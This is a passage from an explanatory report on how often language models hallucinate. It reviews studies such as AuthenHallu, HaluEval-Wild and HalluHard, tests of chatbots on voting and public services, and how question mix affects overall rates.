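The third explanation has the best support, and it fits the evidence on rare facts. A short biography can include only facts that many documents mention, while a long one needs more obscure details. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that Kakru became chief justice of a state high court in February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrongly gave the year as 2009.

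These results come from one 2024 model. The automatic checker matched human annotations on only 89% of claims, so the exact precision is uncertain, though the researchers used the same checker at every length.

Wrong answers also tend to be longer than correct ones when the question needs only a name or a date. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found this in two small open models, and length alone identified wrong answers about as well as some specialized hallucination detectors. But the paper counts refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is usually longer than a name or a date, so refusals may account for some of the difference.

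A model that writes shorter answers than another does not necessarily hallucinate less, since even a brief answer can get the main point wrong. On HalluScore, o3's answers averaged 5 words and it hallucinated on 80% of questions, while Claude Opus 4's answers averaged 25 words and it hallucinated on 33%.

Extra words can add a false detail to an otherwise correct answer. Alansari and Luqman found such details in about 3% of Claude Opus 4's answers and 1% of GPT-5's, which averaged 8 words. (They print these as 0.03% and 0.01%, but 0.03% of 827 answers would be less than one answer.) They suggest that wordier models add more unsupported details. But one Qwen3 model also had a rate of about 3%, with answers that averaged fewer than 10 words, so length can't be the only reason.

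## Hallucinations in real conversations

Researchers wrote or selected nearly all the questions in the tests described so far, so those tests can't show how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. Records of real conversations give a better estimate. In a 2023 sample, almost a third of the answers contained a hallucination, and the rate was highest for questions about numbers and dates. Newer models do much better on many of the same tasks, but in early 2026 leading models still made many unsupported claims when asked for detailed answers with sources.

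### Four hundred conversations from 2023

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) built a data set, AuthenHallu, from a public collection of a million conversations that people had with language models between April and August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, and left out toxic conversations and topics that mainly involved stories or code. They sorted the remaining conversations, about 25,600, into 24 topics and drew 400 in proportion to the size of each topic. Human annotators then labelled all 800 answers.

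The annotators found hallucinations in 251 answers, or 31.4%. Of the 400 conversations, 163 had at least one. The table shows the rates for some topics.

| Topic | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and number problems | 60% |
| Dates, time and calendar | 60% |
| AI models and machine learning | 42% |
| Medicine and health | 36% |
| Geography and world affairs | 32% |
| Finance and investment | 28% |
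| Life advice and human experience | 20% |
| Business emails and writing | 17% |
| Jokes | 0% |

Ren and colleagues attribute the high rates for numbers and dates to models' weakness at calculation and at reasoning about time. Life advice, the topic in the table closest to opinion questions, had a below-average rate.

Each topic has only about 17 conversations on average. If the model hallucinated in 12 of 20 conversations on a topic, the rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. The samples are therefore too small to establish that mathematics questions were more likely to cause hallucinations than medical ones.

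The overall rate also depends on a broad definition of hallucination. Ren and colleagues count faulty arithmetic, which some researchers classify as a reasoning error instead. One conversation included a problem in which a bat and a ball cost $1.20 together and the ball costs $0.20 more than the bat. The model made an algebra mistake and didn't find the bat's correct price, $0.50. Ren and colleagues also count replies that don't address the question. When a user asked how to make amphetamines, for example, the model described what amphetamine is. Of the 251 hallucinations, 85 conflicted with the user's input in a similar way. Excluding them would lower the rate to about 21%, if none of them contained a false statement.

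Even trained annotators found it difficult to decide what counts as a hallucination. Three of them independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and their agreement was 0.591 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At this hallucination rate, that means two annotators gave an answer the same label about 82% of the time. One annotator labelled the other 200 conversations alone.

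The bigger limitation is that the models are old. The dataset covers 25 models, but 63% of the conversations are with three small open ones, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and Alpaca-13B. Only five conversations are with GPT-4.

### Difficult questions from ChatGPT users

An earlier data set, *HaluEval-Wild* (Zhu, Yang and Sun, 2024), kept only questions that were likely to cause hallucinations. The researchers started with about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They trained a classifier to find questions like those that ChatGPT had answered with phrases such as "As an AI language model". They then selected 100 questions of each of five kinds, all of which had made Alpaca, a weak model, hallucinate. GPT-4 judged the answers. The table shows the hallucination rates for three models of the time.

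| Kind | Example | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information the model can't have | Where am I located? | 14% | 26% | 64% |
| Complex reasoning | Write a C++ program that lists the users on a Linux computer | 33% | 60% | 83% |
| Inappropriate content | Tell me a joke about women | 25% | 28% | 35% |
| Input or output other than text | How do I give you a picture? | 9% | 41% | 71% |
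| Confused or mistaken question | Why is it incorrect that 10 + 9 is 19? | 12% | 22% | 49% |

Complex reasoning questions had the highest hallucination rate for six of the eight models other than Alpaca. They were also the longest, averaging 47 words, compared with 16 to 32 for the other kinds.

The test uses the word "hallucination" loosely, as its category of inappropriate content shows. One example of a hallucinated answer in that category is a joke about a woman who keeps sneezing because of a powder puff, which may be in poor taste but makes no factual claim. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter also makes the rates much higher than they would be for ordinary questions.

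These rates are now mainly of historical interest. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classified 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. In 2023, for example, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Recent models given the same prompts rarely invented a reference.

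Queen and Zou list letter counting and arithmetic in unusual number bases among the expired findings, but hallucinations in niche domains and difficulty with two-step questions as only weakened. A repeat of AuthenHallu with current models might therefore find a much lower hallucination rate for mathematics, which might no longer be among the worst topics.

### Specialist questions over several turns

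*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in simulated three-turn conversations. Each conversation began with one of 950 prepared questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines or programming. A language model played the user and wrote a follow-up question after each of the first two answers. The tested models had instructions to cite a source for every factual claim.

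For the first three subjects, an automatic judge picked up to five claims from each answer and looked up their sources. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not fully support it. For example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its questions must have answers that don't change over time. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages, functions and arguments, and scored each answer as a whole rather than each claim.

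| Subject | GPT-5.2 with thinking | The same, with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped a lot with research papers and medicine, but it didn't improve GPT-5.2's answers about law or Claude's about programming. On research papers, it mostly stopped the models from inventing sources. The share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of its claims. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results.

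These rates include more than false claims. A true claim counts as a hallucination if the model attributes it to the wrong paper, and so does a claim that the source supports only in part. The choice of questions affects the rates at least as much as this definition does. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models can have a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact, a test that asks for long answers on well-documented topics, even without search. On HalluHard, GPT-5 averaged 65% with thinking and 72% without.

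In conversations about law, research and medicine, hallucinations became more common in later turns. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since they tended to ask for more specific information. Asking a model the same follow-up questions without the earlier conversation would distinguish between these explanations. In programming, the rate fell in later turns, perhaps because the conversations moved from building a whole program to fixing one function.

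GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions was 46.4% without thinking, 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three levels tested, although it cited 46% more sources at high effort than at low. This agrees with the experiments on factual questions, in which some thinking helped but more did not reliably help further.

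Programming languages offer a rough test of whether models hallucinate more about rare subjects, because Fan and colleagues built the questions for each language in the same way. With thinking turned off, GPT-5 hallucinated in 29% of its answers about Python, which is very widely used, 47% about R, 62% about Elixir and 63% about Scala.

In a separate test with short questions, models hallucinated more about obscure artworks and research papers than about invented ones, and they abstained more often on the invented ones. The questions covered details such as the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and the gallery that represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented one. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work appears in the training text just enough to encourage models to guess. The known-name features that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude would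 fit this explanation.

### Voting, public services and news

Chatbots can also get questions about public services wrong because the right answer changes with time and place. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which the British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Fact checkers marked the answers to 22 questions, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

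Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it. An answer about prescription charges could be right for England but wrong for Scotland, where prescriptions are free. These facts need not be rare in the training text. Outdated information may even be more common there than current information, because people have had longer to write about it.

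Full Fact also scored sourcing, consistency and balance, so an answer could score badly without containing anything false. The same is true of the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters reviewed more than 3,000 answers about the news. They judged whether each answer was accurate, gave enough context and kept opinion separate from fact.

According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes a report by the US broadcaster NPR, the consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

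Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. If the differences are real, voters asking about this subject would gain more by changing chatbots than by avoiding certain questions.

### Risky questions and common questions

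A type of question can be very likely to make a model hallucinate and still cause few of the hallucinations people encounter, if they rarely ask it. If the model states all its wrong answers with confidence, the number of hallucinations from each type is the number of questions of that type multiplied by their error rate. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 1,000 questions.

| Type | Questions | Error rate | Hallucinations | Share of all hallucinations |
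|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 800 | 3% | 24 | 48% |
| Long-tail facts | 40 | 40% | 16 | 32% |
| Several steps of reasoning | 60 | 10% | 6 | 12% |
| Opinions | 100 | 4% | 4 | 8% |
| All | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 100% |

A question about a long-tail fact is 13 times as likely to produce a hallucination as one about a common fact, but questions about common facts produce more hallucinations in total. Halving the error rate for common facts would prevent 12 hallucinations, compared with 8 for long-tail facts. The error rate is more useful to a user about to ask for an obscure date, while the last two columns are more useful to a developer trying to reduce the total.

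The overall hallucination rate can also change if people ask the same model a different mix of questions. Suppose the model serves people researching their family history, who ask 200 questions about long-tail facts and only 640 about common ones. It would produce about 109 hallucinations instead of 50, and 73% of them would be in answers to the long-tail questions. People may also ask harder questions as models improve, which would hide some of the improvement.

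AuthenHallu's overall rate reflects how often people raised each topic in the conversations that passed its filters. HaluEval-Wild has 100 questions of each kind, and HalluHard's average gives its four subjects equal weight. The averages of these last two would match ordinary use only if people asked each kind of question equally often.

Developers could measure hallucination in ordinary use by checking the conversations people have with their services. They would need an automatic judge to check a large sample, and the choice of judge could greatly affect the result. Ren and colleagues had six open models look for the hallucinations in AuthenHallu without search. Their results imply that Mistral-7B flagged about 14% of the answers and Gemma-3-27B about 42%, while human annotators found hallucinations in 31%.

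A judge can get the total right and still be wrong about individual answers. Qwen3-32B flagged about 256 answers and the annotators flagged 251, but only about 162 answers were in both groups. A company using such a judge could therefore report an accurate overall rate and still be mistaken about which kinds of question cause the most hallucinations. Judges that can search the web should do better, especially on obscure facts, which a judge without search may not know either.
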